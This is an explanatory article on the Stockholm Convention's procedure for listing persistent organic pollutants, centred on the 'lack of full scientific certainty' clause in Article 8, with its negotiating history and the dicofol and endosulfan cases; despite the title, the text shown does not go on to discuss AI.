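# The Stockholm Convention's lack-of-certainty clause in POPs Review Committee decisions, and what it teaches about screening AI capabilities

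## How a chemical is added to the Stockholm Convention

The Stockholm Convention on Persistent Organic Pollutants is a treaty under which governments ban, restrict or reduce releases of toxic chemicals that last for years and spread across borders. Governments adopted it on 22 May 2001, and it took effect on 17 May 2004. The United Nations' official membership record, *Stockholm Convention on Persistent Organic Pollutants*, lists 186 parties. The United States signed the treaty in 2001 but has never ratified it. The treaty started with a short list of chemicals and a procedure, in Article 8, for adding more. One sentence of that article deals with proposals on which the science is incomplete. Anyone drawing up an international list of dangerous AI capabilities would face the same difficulty and could learn from how this rule has worked.

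### Why it takes a treaty

A persistent organic pollutant (POP) is a carbon-based chemical with four properties. It is persistent, meaning that sunlight, water and microbes break it down very slowly. It bioaccumulates, meaning that living things take it in faster than they get rid of it, so its concentration in their bodies rises above that in their surroundings. It undergoes long-range transport, meaning that air, water or migrating animals carry it far from where it was released. It is also harmful. Durability is useful in a pesticide or flame retardant, and before anyone understood the harm, it was a selling point for many of these substances, according to *Summary report, 29 September* (2025) from the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a reporting service that covers environmental talks.

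National law is poorly suited to this combination. POPs reach regions where nobody has ever made or used them, as Defra, the British environment ministry, notes in *Call for comments on a revised draft risk profile* (2026). The treaty's preamble singles out the Arctic, where the chemicals become more concentrated at each step up the food chain and contaminate the traditional foods of indigenous communities. A government there can ban a pesticide and still find it in local fish, because it has no authority over the fields and factories upwind. The country spraying the pesticide gets all of the benefit but suffers only part of the damage, so it has little reason to stop alone.

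Parties' duties for a chemical depend on which of three annexes it is in. The Secretariat of the Stockholm Convention, the treaty's permanent staff, published the text and annexes in *Stockholm Convention on Persistent Organic Pollutants (POPs)* (2020).

- Annex A is for elimination. Parties must end production and use, and may trade the chemical only for permitted uses or for safe disposal. A party can register for a specific exemption, a time-limited permission to go on making or using the chemical for a named purpose. Exemptions normally lapse after five years.
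- Annex B is for restriction. It contains DDT, which parties may still use against disease-carrying insects, and PFOS, a fluorinated chemical with a few remaining permitted uses.
- Annex C is for by-products that nobody makes on purpose, such as the dioxins that form when waste burns in the presence of chlorine. A ban on production would be pointless here, so parties must instead cut releases, with elimination as the goal "where feasible".

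A chemical can be listed in more than one annex. Hexachlorobenzene is in both Annex A and Annex C because manufacturers have produced it deliberately and combustion also creates it.

### Nomination and the screening criteria

Only a party to the convention can nominate a chemical, so campaign groups, companies and the expert committee that reviews nominations cannot. The party's proposal has to identify the chemical, give evidence on each of the four properties and state the reasons for concern. Where possible, it should also compare the doses known to be toxic with the levels measured or predicted far from the source. The Secretariat checks that the proposal contains the required information and passes it to the committee.

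A nominated chemical goes to the Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee ("the Committee"), which first compares it with the screening criteria in Annex D. Two brominated flame retardants used in plastics were on the agenda for this step in September 2026, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *22nd Meeting of the Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee*. Norway had nominated decabromodiphenylethane, and the European Union had nominated a phthalate known as TBPH.

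Annex D's numerical criteria include half-lives and bioconcentration factors. A chemical's half-life is the time it takes for half of it to break down. With a half-life of six months in soil, a quarter of the chemical is left after one year and a sixteenth after two. The bioconcentration factor is the chemical's concentration in an aquatic animal divided by its concentration in the surrounding water. The bioaccumulation factor also counts what the animal takes in with its food. At the treaty's threshold of 5,000, a fish carries the chemical at 5,000 times the concentration in the water.

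Where nobody has measured either factor, the Committee can use log Kow, which predicts build-up in fat from a laboratory test rather than from measurements in animals. Chemists let the substance distribute between water and octanol, an oily alcohol that stands in for body fat, then divide its concentration in the octanol by its concentration in the water. Log Kow is the logarithm of that ratio, so a value of 5 means the concentration in the octanol is 100,000 times that in the water. The last number is a half-life in air of two days. In that time, air moving at 20 kilometres an hour covers nearly 1,000 kilometres, and half of the chemical is still intact.

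Each number has an alternative in words beside it:

| Property | Numerical test | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | Half-life above two months in water, or above six months in soil or in sediment | Evidence that the chemical is "otherwise sufficiently persistent" to justify considering it |
| Bioaccumulation | Bioconcentration or bioaccumulation factor above 5,000 in aquatic species; in the absence of such data, log Kow above 5 | Other reasons for concern, such as high bioaccumulation in other species or high toxicity; or monitoring data from living things |
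| Long-range transport | Half-life in air above two days, for a chemical that migrates significantly through air | Levels of potential concern measured far from the source; or monitoring data showing that transport may have occurred |
| Adverse effects | None | Evidence of harm to health or the environment; or toxicity data indicating the potential for damage |

A proposal must satisfy all four rows, but any one route within a row is enough. For example, a chemical with a bioconcentration factor of 3,000 fails the numerical test for bioaccumulation but can still meet that criterion by another route, such as monitoring that finds enough of it in wild animals. The two-day figure applies only to the transport route that relies on a chemical's physical properties or on computer models, so a party with measurements from a remote place can make its case without it. The row for harm has no numerical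 threshold. Article 8(3) requires the Committee to apply the criteria "in a flexible and transparent way", weighing all the information together.

The criteria in Annex D are hard to change because parties can amend them only by consensus. Parties can add a chemical to Annexes A, B or C by a vote if they cannot reach consensus. The Stockholm Convention's *Text of the Convention* lists amendments to those three annexes and the addition of an annex on settling disputes, but no change to Annex D. The criteria are also used outside the listing procedure. A party that already runs an approval scheme for new pesticides or industrial chemicals must regulate with the aim of keeping new substances with these characteristics off the market.

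### Who sits on the Committee and how it decides

The Committee has 31 members. Governments nominate them, and the Conference of the Parties (COP), the meeting of all member states, appoints them. The Stockholm Convention's *SC-1/7*, the COP decision that set up the Committee in 2005, divided the seats by region: eight for Africa, eight for Asia and the Pacific, seven for Western Europe and other states, five for Latin America and the Caribbean, and three for Central and Eastern Europe. The Stockholm Convention's *POPRC Members* shows the same split today. Members must be experts in assessing or managing chemicals. They serve four-year terms, no more than two in a row, and sign a declaration of interests before taking part.

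The Committee's members are specialists, but governments pick them. Any party can attend the meetings as an observer, as can outside bodies that the COP has admitted, and the Committee can invite up to 30 more experts to help it.

Article 19(6) requires the Committee to make "every effort" to adopt its recommendations by consensus. Only if those efforts fail can it adopt a recommendation by a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting. If all 31 members vote, a recommendation needs 21 votes, so 11 members can block it. A recommendation to list a chemical goes to the COP with the Committee's reasons and any dissenting views, so members who lose a vote can still present their objections to the governments that make the final decision.

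### From risk profile to recommendation

If a proposal passes screening, the Committee prepares a risk profile under Annex E. Screening mostly concerns the chemical's properties, while the risk profile covers its sources, how much is released, what happens to it after release, monitoring results, and the exposure of people and wildlife, both locally and through long-range transport. Annex E calls for this information only "as far as possible", but it requires a bioconcentration or bioaccumulation factor based on measured values unless the Committee judges that monitoring data are sufficient. Parties and observers comment on a draft before the Committee completes the profile.

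Then comes the decision on which most of the later disputes turn. Under Article 8(7)(a), the Committee has to decide whether the chemical is "likely as a result of its long-range environmental transport" to cause "significant adverse human health and/or environmental effects", and whether those effects are "such that global action is warranted". If it decides that they are, the proposal proceeds. The next sentence is the lack-of-certainty clause:

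> Lack of full scientific certainty shall not prevent the proposal from proceeding.

The lack-of-certainty clause applies after screening and before anyone has formally weighed the costs of control. Article 8(4), which governs the screening decision, has no such clause.

After a positive decision, the Committee asks for information under Annex F and prepares a risk management evaluation. The evaluation covers possible control measures and their costs, whether alternatives exist and are affordable, and the effects on health, farming, jobs and waste disposal. A member who thinks a chemical is too useful to lose has no formal place to say so earlier, during the risk profile, because the Committee is then deciding only whether the chemical's transport is likely to do significant harm on a scale that calls for global action. In practice, members can presumably anticipate the costs at that stage.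 After completing the evaluation, the Committee uses both documents to recommend whether the COP should consider the chemical for listing, and in which annex.

### Proposals that the Committee sets aside or defers

If the Committee finds that a proposal fails the screening criteria, it sets the proposal aside, but under Article 8(5) any party may resubmit it with a justification for reconsidering it. If the Committee sets it aside again, the party can challenge that decision, and the COP considers the matter at its next session. The COP can decide, based on the Annex D criteria and any additional information it has received, that the proposal should proceed.

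Article 8(8) gives a similar remedy after a negative decision on the risk profile, but the party must go to the COP first rather than straight back to the Committee. The party asks the COP to consider having the Committee invite more information for up to one year, after which the Committee reconsiders the proposal. If the Committee rejects it again, the party can challenge that decision before the COP. If the COP agrees with the party, the Committee must go on to the risk management evaluation.

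Article 8 allows these appeals only when a party that wants a chemical listed is contesting a refusal. A party that thinks the Committee was wrong to let a proposal through has to make its case in the COP or, as a last step, decline to accept the listing.

Article 8(7) provides for only two outcomes, proceeding with a proposal or setting it aside, but in practice the Committee has also deferred decisions to a later meeting. The POPs Review Committee's *Dechlorane Plus draft risk management evaluation* records that Dechlorane Plus, a chlorinated flame retardant, passed screening at the fifteenth meeting and that the Committee deferred its decision on the draft risk profile at the sixteenth. The Committee also deferred a decision on a Swiss proposal covering a group of dioxins and related compounds containing bromine. *Further background information*, a British government note, reports that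 the proposal passed screening at the twentieth meeting and that the Committee put off the next decision for a year at the twenty-first, in 2025. The appeals in Article 8 apply to proposals that the Committee has set aside, so a party cannot use them to contest a deferral.

### The COP's decision, and who it binds

The Committee makes recommendations, but the COP, which meets every two years, decides whether to list a chemical, in which annex, and with which exemptions. Under Article 8(9), the COP must take due account of the Committee's recommendations, "including any scientific uncertainty", and decide "in a precautionary manner". A listing is an amendment to an annex, so parties must receive the proposed text at least six months before the meeting. They try to reach consensus first. If they can't, Article 21(3) allows them to adopt the listing by a three-quarters majority of the parties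 present and voting.

That rule covers amendments, including listings. The COP has never agreed on a general rule for its other decisions. IPEN (2025), an international network of environmental groups, complained that the relevant paragraph, rule 45.1, had been in brackets (meaning parties had not agreed to it) since the COP adopted its rules of procedure in 2005. IPEN wanted the brackets removed so that one or a few parties could not cause a deadlock.

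Even a unanimous listing does not bind every party. An amendment takes effect one year after the United Nations formally notifies parties of it, except for those that opt out in writing within that year and those that have chosen to opt in to each listing. A state may make that choice when it joins, by declaring that no new listing will apply to it until it separately ratifies that listing. Eighteen states have such a declaration in force, including China, India, Russia, Canada, Australia, Argentina and South Korea.

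In May 2023, for example, the COP adopted listings for Dechlorane Plus, the insecticide methoxychlor and UV-328, an additive that protects plastics from sunlight, according to the Stockholm Convention website. Notification went out on 26 February 2024, and the listings took effect exactly a year later. The United Nations' *Entry into Force of Amendments to Annex A* (2025) names six parties that had opted out. The United Kingdom declined all three listings, Singapore and Thailand two each, and Ethiopia, Norway and the European Union one each.

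An opt-out can be temporary. New Zealand declined the 2009 listings but withdrew its refusal in December 2016. Countries that opt in can take years to do so. According to the United Nations record, China ratified the 2009 listings in December 2013, and India accepted some of them in December 2020, eleven years after the COP's decision.

A listing still affects a state that stays out of it, because the trade rules treat that state as a non-party for the chemical. Before another party can export the chemical to it under an exemption, the state must provide an annual certification of what it will use the chemical for and that it will minimise or prevent releases.

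## What "lack of full scientific certainty" means in Article 8

The lack-of-certainty clause comes straight after a finding by the Committee that a chemical is "likely" to do significant harm. The treaty does not explain how the two fit together. The clause may only protect a finding that the Committee has already made, or it may also affect how much evidence the Committee needs to make one. On the second reading, the clause could allow a chemical to proceed that would otherwise fail.

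### The clause word by word

"Full" is the most important word in the phrase. Without it, the clause could seem to let a proposal proceed with no scientific support at all. The word makes clear that a proposal cannot be stopped because its evidence falls short of complete certainty, as all real evidence does, but it does not specify how far short the evidence may fall.

The word "scientific" limits the clause to doubts that research could in principle resolve, such as how fast a chemical breaks down in cold seawater or what dose weakens a seal's immune system. But the finding in the preceding sentence of Article 8 also requires judging whether the effects are "significant" and whether they warrant global action, which no experiment can settle. A member who accepts all the data but thinks the harm is too small for a treaty is not relying on scientific uncertainty, so the clause does not apply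 to that objection.

"Shall not prevent" is binding, but it only stops the Committee from rejecting a proposal for lack of full scientific certainty. The Committee can still set a chemical aside for other reasons, such as evidence that suggests it is harmless.

Lastly, the clause concerns whether "the proposal" proceeds. The next step is the risk management evaluation, so nobody has to stop making or using anything at this point.

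### A narrow reading and a broad one

On the narrow reading, the Committee first decides whether harm is likely, using whatever standard it thinks "likely" implies. The clause applies only if the Committee decides that harm is likely, and it prevents any remaining doubt from holding up the proposal.

The layout of the article favours this reading. In the treaty text published by InforMEA, a United Nations database of environmental agreements, the clause is in subparagraph (a), which covers chemicals the Committee has found likely to do harm. It is not in the opening words of paragraph 7, where it would govern the whole decision, or in subparagraph (b), which covers proposals that should not proceed. The wording of Annex D also favours this reading. There, a party can get a chemical through screening with data showing that transport "may have occurred" and that there is a "potential for damage".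 The drafters could have reused these weaker expressions for the later decision, but they wrote "likely". If doubtful evidence of a possibility were enough there too, the second test would add little to the first.

The narrow reading makes the clause almost redundant, because subparagraph (a) already provides that the proposal "shall proceed" once the Committee has found harm likely. Lawyers generally avoid interpreting a treaty in a way that makes one of its sentences redundant. A defender of the narrow reading can reply that negotiators often repeat a point for reassurance, and that the sentence still prevents a member from conceding that harm is likely and then asking for proof before the next stage begins. That seems right, but it is a minor effect for a sentence that negotiators argued over so much.

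On the broad reading, the clause also guides the finding itself, so thin evidence may be enough for "likely". This reading gives the clause a purpose and suits a treaty whose preamble describes precaution as "embedded" within it. It also suits a committee that has to judge chemicals few people have studied. In 2009, the Committee linked the clause to its finding on endosulfan by putting both in the same sentence.

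Taken to its limit, though, the broad reading means that weak evidence is never a reason to stop. Any chemical that passes screening would then have to go forward, leaving subparagraph (b) with hardly any cases to cover. The phrase "lack of full certainty" also doesn't naturally describe a near-total absence of data, such as when only two small studies exist.

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing the amount of evidence with how probable it makes the harm. A few studies can make harm 70% probable if they all point the same way and the chemical closely resembles a known pollutant, while a hundred studies can leave it at 20%. The more defensible version of the broad reading is that the Committee may find harm likely on little direct evidence, provided that all its evidence, including inference from the chemical's properties, makes harm likely. Its finding on commercial pentaBDE, a flame-retardant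 mixture, fits this version. According to a collection of evaluations from UNEP, the United Nations Environment Programme, the Committee concluded that parts of the mixture were likely to cause significant harm "due to the characteristics of its components". The Committee predicted harm from those characteristics without requiring a count of injured animals in the Arctic.

As guidance for this stage, the Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee endorsed a document that gives examples of its past practices and decisions under Annex E, rather than a formal definition. Members can therefore argue from precedent, but they may disagree about whether a past decision supports a broad reading or rested on strong evidence.

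### Other precautionary wording in and around the treaty

The convention's precautionary provisions differ in whom they bind and what they require. Even so, people often treat the lack-of-certainty clause as one instance of a general precautionary rule that applies throughout the convention.

| Provision | Where it applies | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Principle 15, Rio Declaration | Environmental policy in general | Bars states from using lack of full certainty to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage |
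| Preamble | No particular decision | Acknowledges that precaution underlies the parties' concerns |
| Article 1 | The treaty as a whole | Sets the objective of protecting health and the environment, "mindful of" Principle 15 |
| Article 8(3) | Screening | Requires the Committee to apply the criteria flexibly and transparently |
| Article 8(7)(a) | Risk profile | Stops lack of full certainty from blocking a proposal |
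| Article 8(9) | The COP's decision on listing | Requires the COP to take account of uncertainty and decide "in a precautionary manner" |

The clause takes its phrase about full scientific certainty from Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, a non-binding text that governments adopted at the 1992 Earth Summit, but drops most of the rest. Principle 15 applies to "serious or irreversible" damage, while Article 8 requires only "significant" effects. Principle 15 also covers only cost-effective measures and makes allowance for states' capabilities. The clause contains neither limit, since costs are considered later in the Stockholm procedure. In one respect Principle 15 is easier to meet, because it requires only a "threat" of damage, which need not be likely.

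Article 8(3) covers the Committee's method and does not mention uncertainty. It lets the Committee weigh a strong result on one property alongside a borderline result on another, but the Committee must still be satisfied that the chemical meets the criteria.

Article 8(9) goes further than the clause because it is a positive instruction about how to decide, but it is vague. Governments must take "due account" of any scientific uncertainty while being precautionary, and a government that opposes a listing can emphasise the requirement to consider uncertainty. IPEN, the campaign network, reads the precautionary language as broadly as it can. Its guide for delegates considering nine new chemicals described the treaty as recognising that incomplete certainty should not stop a substance "proceeding in the evaluation or listing". The words "or listing" go beyond the clause, which does not apply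 to the COP's decision.

In a 2002 survey of precautionary rules, the American law professor Richard Stewart separated "non-preclusion" versions, under which uncertainty does not automatically rule out regulation, from stronger versions that require a margin of safety, the best available technology, or a ban until the promoter of an activity shows that it poses no appreciable risk. Article 8's clause belongs to the first group, which is the weakest. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2003) described the convention as a framework "based on the precautionary principle", but after hard bargaining, negotiators left that phrase out of the preamble, Article 1 and Article 8.

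### How negotiators arrived at the wording

When a treaty's meaning is unclear, the international rules on interpretation allow lawyers to consult the record of its negotiation. The Stockholm Convention's record covers 1998 to 2000 and shows that negotiators disagreed about precaution from the start.

Government experts met in Bangkok in October 1998 to work out how the treaty would add chemicals to its initial twelve. A UNEP official warned that scientific uncertainty and a lack of data might make any criteria hard to apply, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 26–30 October 1998* (1998). Greenpeace wanted flexible criteria backed by the precautionary principle. The chemical industry's international association asked for a practical process based on "sound science". The United States wanted the treaty to cover pollutants that pose significant risks through long-range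 transport, on a scale large enough to warrant global action. Much of that language is in the finding the Committee now has to make.

The following March, the secretariat circulated UNEP's *Draft proposal on procedures for identifying persistent organic pollutants* (1999). The draft already included the "likely" test as the stated purpose of the Committee's review and called for the Committee to apply the screening criteria flexibly. It had no lack-of-certainty clause and no obvious place for one, because the Committee was to prepare the risk profile and the risk management evaluation together and then make a single decision.

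The experts changed that at their second meeting, in Vienna in June 1999. Canada, with the European Union's support, called for two separate reviews, and the United States asked for explicit text on what would happen if the Committee decided a proposal should proceed. This created the decision point where the clause now applies. Norway wanted a reference to the precautionary approach both at screening and in the risk profile. Australia thought the convention's mandate already covered the idea, and the United States preferred to put it in the preamble. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 14–18 June 1999* (1999) also describes an argument over the word "significant". Germany, Senegal, Finland and Greenpeace wanted to delete it. Finland and Greenpeace explained that the test already required effects serious enough for global action. The United States, Australia and Mexico wanted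 to keep the word, and it stayed.

By March 2000 the positions had hardened. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 20–25 March 2000* (2000) lists Norway, the Gambia, Mali and Ecuador among those who supported including the precautionary principle in the listing article. Russia saw a contradiction between applying the principle and applying scientific criteria. The United States objected that the principle had no internationally agreed definition. Japan, which had earlier tried to delete the word "flexible", now proposed replacing it with "preventative". Delegates settled none of this and left "flexible", "preventative" and the reference to the principle in square brackets.

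The final session opened in Johannesburg that December. New Zealand presented a text for JUSCANZ, a negotiating group named after Japan, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, that cut the bracketed language on acting despite a lack of scientific certainty. The European Union answered that without the precautionary principle the treaty would be "devoid of meaning". Australia complained that the EU's wording departed from Principle 15 and could help people dismiss objective analysis. The United States preferred a reference to precaution in the preamble, which would have had little legal effect, according to CorpWatch's *South Africa* account of the talks.

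According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 4–9 December 2000* (2000), several countries in a closed drafting group on the Friday backed language that would let a proposal proceed despite "lack of scientific certainty". One country, which the Bulletin does not identify, asked to add "full". The addition brought the sentence closer to the Rio text but also weakened it, because excusing a lack of full certainty excuses less than excusing a lack of certainty altogether.

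Delegates approved the deal at about half past six on Sunday morning. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Fifth Meeting of the Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee on Persistent Organic Pollutants* (2000) describes it as a package to settle all issues about the "principle or approach" of precaution. The EU and its allies got the clause into the treaty's operative text, along with the COP's duty to decide in a precautionary manner and a right of appeal to the COP when the Committee rejects a proposal. They failed to get the word "principle" or their preferred objective of eliminating POPs by applying that principle. The JUSCANZ countries kept the softer "approach" and tied it to Principle 15. The preamble also gained a line on trade and environmental agreements supporting each other, a softer version of what Australia had sought.

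The appeals process was also a compromise. The EU had wanted the COP to take a fresh look, considering the Committee's criteria without being bound by them. The final text requires the COP to base its decision on Annex D when it reviews a screening decision.

Delegates had made a similar trade over the numbers in Annex D three days earlier. At Vienna, the EU had wanted the threshold for persistence to be a half-life in water of two months, while the United States and Japan wanted six. For bioaccumulation, Denmark favoured a log Kow threshold of 4 and Japan 5. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 7 December 2000* (2000) shows delegates accepting a Canadian proposal that combined the more cautious threshold for persistence, two months, with the less cautious one for bioaccumulation, 5.

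The negotiating history does not settle which reading is correct. The fight over "full" suggests that delegates cared about how much doubt the clause would excuse, which counts against the reading that it excuses any amount. But Canada presented the package as a way to put precaution into practice in the listing procedure, which counts against the reading that the sentence is redundant. The two sides could probably agree because each expected to keep reading the sentence its own way. One delegate, tired of the argument, predicted that the choice of words would not change the treaty's effectiveness at all.

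### How much proof, and who has to supply it

The legal concepts of standard of proof and burden of proof help identify what the clause leaves open. The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be before a decision-maker accepts a claim. The burden of proof determines who loses if the evidence falls short. In a typical civil lawsuit in England or the United States, the standard is "more likely than not" and the burden is on the person suing. A legislature could change one without changing the other, for instance by keeping the burden on the person suing but requiring nearly conclusive evidence.

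The clause limits the standard of proof by ruling out a demand for full certainty. It does not shift the burden of proof to manufacturers, who have no duty under Article 8 to show that their chemicals are safe. A party has to make the initial case for listing a chemical. The Committee then gathers evidence from everyone, but the proposal goes no further unless the Committee finds harm likely. In that sense, supporters of a listing bear the risk that evidence is missing, an issue that came up again in 2025 over the brominated dioxins.

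Negotiators could have shifted some of that risk. At Vienna, Sweden opposed requiring toxicity data from the nominating party, arguing that evidence that a chemical builds up after long-range transport should be enough to cause concern. Sweden's approach would have come close to presuming harm from persistence and bioaccumulation. Annex D as adopted still requires evidence of harm or toxicity data that indicate a potential for harm.

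If certainty is too high a bar, where should the bar be? A simple calculation gives an answer. Let p be the probability that the chemical does the harm. Let C1 be the cost of acting wrongly, meaning against a chemical that turns out to be harmless, and C2 the cost of wrongly failing to act against a harmful one. Someone who acts makes a mistake only if the chemical is harmless, so the expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × C1. Someone who does not act makes a mistake only if it is harmful, and the expected cost is p × C2. Acting is the better choice when

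p × C2 > (1 − p) × C1

and rearranging gives

p > C1 / (C1 + C2).

Suppose that replacing a flame retardant needlessly would cost $200 million, and that leaving a harmful one in use would do $1.8 billion of damage. The threshold for acting is then a probability of harm of 200 / (200 + 1,800), or 10%. If the evidence puts the probability at 30%, the expected cost of acting is $140 million and the expected cost of not acting is $540 million, so governments should act even though the chemical is probably harmless. The two costs might be reversed for a medicine that has no substitute and a mild effect on wildlife. The threshold would then be 90%, and at the same 30% probability governments should not act.

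Both thresholds are compatible with the clause. The formula gives a threshold of exactly 1 only if C2 is zero, which means that missing a harmful chemical would do no damage. The clause rules out a threshold of 1 but sets no other number. Article 8 also attaches no percentage to the word "likely". In ordinary speech, "likely" suggests better than even odds, which would be the right threshold only if the two mistakes were equally bad. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses the word for probabilities of at least 66%.

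At this stage, "acting" means starting a risk management evaluation, which changes the calculation again. Suppose an unnecessary evaluation costs $2 million and wrongly halting a proposal costs $200 million in extra pollution. The threshold is then about 1%. This is the best practical argument for the broad reading, because it makes little sense to require strong evidence just to begin studying the options. But a positive finding can drive away a chemical's customers before any government has acted, which raises C1, and a party can seek reconsideration of a rejected proposal, which lowers C2. Whatever the cost estimates, the parties agreed on "likely", and a committee that treated a 1% chance as likely would be changing the test.

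The Committee could not easily make this calculation while preparing the risk profile, because it receives most of the information on C1 only afterwards. Members who privately disagree about the costs will probably also disagree about the word "likely".

### Dicofol and the limits of the clause

All of this applies to a chemical that has passed screening. A chemical can also be delayed at the screening stage, as dicofol was. Dicofol is a mite-killing pesticide closely related to DDT and made from it. The European Union nominated it in 2013, but the Committee could not agree in October that it met the screening criteria and put the decision off for a year.

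Supporters could not rely directly on the clause because Article 8(4) has no equivalent for screening. At that step, the Committee must be "satisfied" that the chemical fulfils the criteria. Article 1 and the preamble could support applying precaution to that judgement too, but this reading is hard to defend because Norway asked for precautionary wording at the screening step in 1999 and the parties settled on "flexible and transparent" instead.

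One reason to treat the stages differently was that screening was supposed to be easy to pass. The Vienna meeting recorded that nominating parties should not have to supply exhaustive data, and Britain argued that the assessment of damage should come at a later stage. Since a party could meet the screening test with monitoring data or evidence of potential harm, a lack-of-certainty clause may have seemed unnecessary there. The dicofol case suggests that this was too optimistic, because even an easy test stops a chemical if members disagree about whether the chemical has passed.

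The clause probably would not have resolved the dispute anyway. Dicofol breaks down quickly in neutral or alkaline water but lasts far longer in acidic water, and Annex D's two-month threshold does not specify how acidic the water should be. Delegates had anticipated this kind of problem. Ethiopia questioned whether data from temperate regions held in the tropics, and South Africa noted that some chemicals may last longer in southern African soils. Two members could accept the same half-lives for dicofol and still disagree about whether persistence in some waters was enough. More research would not end that disagreement, because it is about what the criterion means. Article 8(3) helps more than the clause would, because its flexible approach allows the Committee to give weight to the places where a chemical lasts.

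The Committee found in 2014 that dicofol met the criteria, and the COP listed it for elimination in 2019 without any specific exemptions.

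## Endosulfan: mixed evidence and decisions by vote

Endosulfan is an insecticide that farmers have used since the mid-1950s on cotton, soy, rice, tea and many other crops. It was the first chemical on which the Committee voted after failing to reach consensus. The nine substances that the Committee had recommended by 2008 were mostly out of use already, so banning them had little economic effect, but endosulfan was still a large business. India made about 9,900 tonnes a year, more than any other country, and exported it to 31 countries, according to the Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee's *Risk profile on endosulfan* (2009). At least 60 countries had banned it by then.

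The European Community and its member states nominated endosulfan for the Committee's November 2007 meeting. The Committee postponed the proposal for a year because the European risk assessment behind much of the data was not yet public. When the proposal came back in October 2008, India and China argued that the postponement had broken Article 8 and that the Committee should refuse to consider it. UNEP's legal adviser, Masa Nagai, told members that they had followed due procedure, and the Committee voted 24 to 2 to go ahead. These details come from *4th Meeting of the Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee (POPRC-4)* (2008), a report by IISD, which publishes the Earth Negotiations Bulletin.

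### The screening decision of 2008

Members then spent most of a week on the four screening criteria and could not agree that endosulfan met any of them. The Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee's eventual decision, *POPRC-4/5*, contains the evidence they argued over.

| Property | Threshold in Annex D | Evidence on endosulfan |
|---|---|---|
| Half-life in soil | Above six months | 28 to 391 days, counting its main breakdown product |
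| Half-life in water and sediment | Above two months in water, six in sediment | 18 to 21 days in laboratory systems, but with under 0.1% fully broken down |
| Bioconcentration factor | Above 5,000 | 1,000 to 3,000 |
| Log Kow | Above 5 | 4.7 |
| Half-life in air | Above two days | Estimates from under 2 days to 27 days |
| Adverse effects | None | Very toxic to many kinds of animals; damages nerves, blood and kidneys |

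Whether endosulfan met the persistence criterion depended on whether its breakdown product was counted too. Microbes in soil oxidise endosulfan to endosulfan sulfate, which is about as toxic and also kills insects. In the laboratory soil studies that European regulators reviewed, endosulfan had a half-life of 25 to 128 days and the sulfate had one of 123 to 391 days. Endosulfan alone would have fallen short of the six-month threshold (about 183 days) in every study. But a half-life for endosulfan alone counts whatever has turned into sulfate as gone. The Committee counted the two compounds together, reasoning that the sulfate's half-life comes after endosulfan's.

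Adding the two can change the result even when neither compound passes by itself. Suppose that endosulfan has a half-life of 75 days and that all of it turns into sulfate with a half-life of 150 days. If x is the fraction of a quantity of sulfate that would survive to day t, so that x = 2^(−t/150), the share of toxic material left on that day is

2x − x².

On day 150, x is 0.5 and 75% of the original is left, 25% as endosulfan and 50% as sulfate. The total does not fall to 50% until about day 266, well past six months. Real soils convert only part of the endosulfan, and some evaporates, so the true figure would be lower, but the effect is still large. The Swiss researchers Becker, Schenker and Scheringer modelled how long endosulfan lasts in the environment as a whole. They got 33 and 65 days for the two forms of the molecule in the commercial product, and 430 days once they included the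 sulfate. One Committee member doubted those predictions because nobody had validated the model for endosulfan specifically.

Even with the sulfate counted, half of the material is gone in a month at the low end of the combined range, and the Committee conceded that endosulfan would not meet the criterion under some conditions. Annex D does not specify in how many soils the half-life must exceed six months. The Committee treated some soils as enough. This was a judgement about the criterion, and the same kind of judgement later divided members over dicofol.

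Endosulfan failed both numerical tests for bioaccumulation. Its log Kow was 4.7 against a threshold of 5, which on a logarithmic scale means its Kow was only half the required value. The Committee relied instead on the non-numerical criteria, which include high toxicity, and wrote that its concern rested on "the combination of this bioaccumulation potential with high toxicity and ecotoxicity". The reasoning is that harm depends on both how much of a chemical an animal carries and how little it takes to hurt the animal. A fish with a bioconcentration factor of 2,000 carries 40% of what it would carry at the threshold of 5,000, but it is harmed just as much if the chemical does its damage at 40% of the usual dose.

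This argument is sensible and Annex D allows it, but it counts toxicity twice, since toxicity is also the fourth criterion. The treaty also doesn't specify how much extra toxicity makes up for how much missing bioaccumulation. The Committee had some further support from models, which predicted that endosulfan would reach 2.5 times the concentration in their food in air-breathing plant-eaters and 28 times in air-breathing meat-eaters, because these animals exhale it slowly. The Committee described this technique as new and in need of verification.

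The air half-lives mattered less than their spread suggests. The estimate of 27 days came from an experiment at 75°C. The lowest estimate, 47 hours, was an hour short of the two-day threshold, but it came from a standard computer program that tends to underestimate half-lives for complex molecules. Monitoring data could also satisfy the criterion, regardless of the half-life. Researchers had found endosulfan in Arctic air and wildlife, and in the blubber of Antarctic elephant seals at 0.9 and 3.02 billionths of a gram per gram. The Committee acknowledged that nobody knew what those concentrations meant for the seals.

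On the last day the chair, Reiner Arndt of Germany, proposed trying again in 2009. Sweden asked for a vote instead, and a dozen members supported the request. Twenty-one members voted that endosulfan met the criteria, three abstained and nobody voted against. India and China were present but refused to take part.

### The risk profile of 2009

India opened the next meeting by calling the vote "null and void" because the COP had not approved it. Its member took part under protest and later walked out of the group drafting the risk profile. The rest of the group then included his position as one of two possible conclusions, according to IISD's *Briefing Note on the 5th Meeting of the POPRC* (2009). Option 1 was that endosulfan was likely to do significant harm and its review should proceed, and Option 2 was that the gaps in the data were too large.

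Sierra Leone, supported by Japan and Ghana, wanted another year to fill the gaps. Switzerland cited the lack-of-certainty clause in response, and France argued that more data on DNA damage and persistence would barely affect a profile that was already solid. Arndt first suggested a postponement, then offered a compromise in which members would adopt Option 1, add wording about the lack of full scientific certainty and keep collecting toxicity data. Japan accepted. Switzerland recalled that the Committee had done something similar in 2006 for chlordecone, another pesticide. India refused and questioned the legal basis for filling gaps in the risk profile after the Committee had moved on to the next stage. Members voted 20 to 4 to hold a vote, then 22 to 1 to let the proposal proceed.

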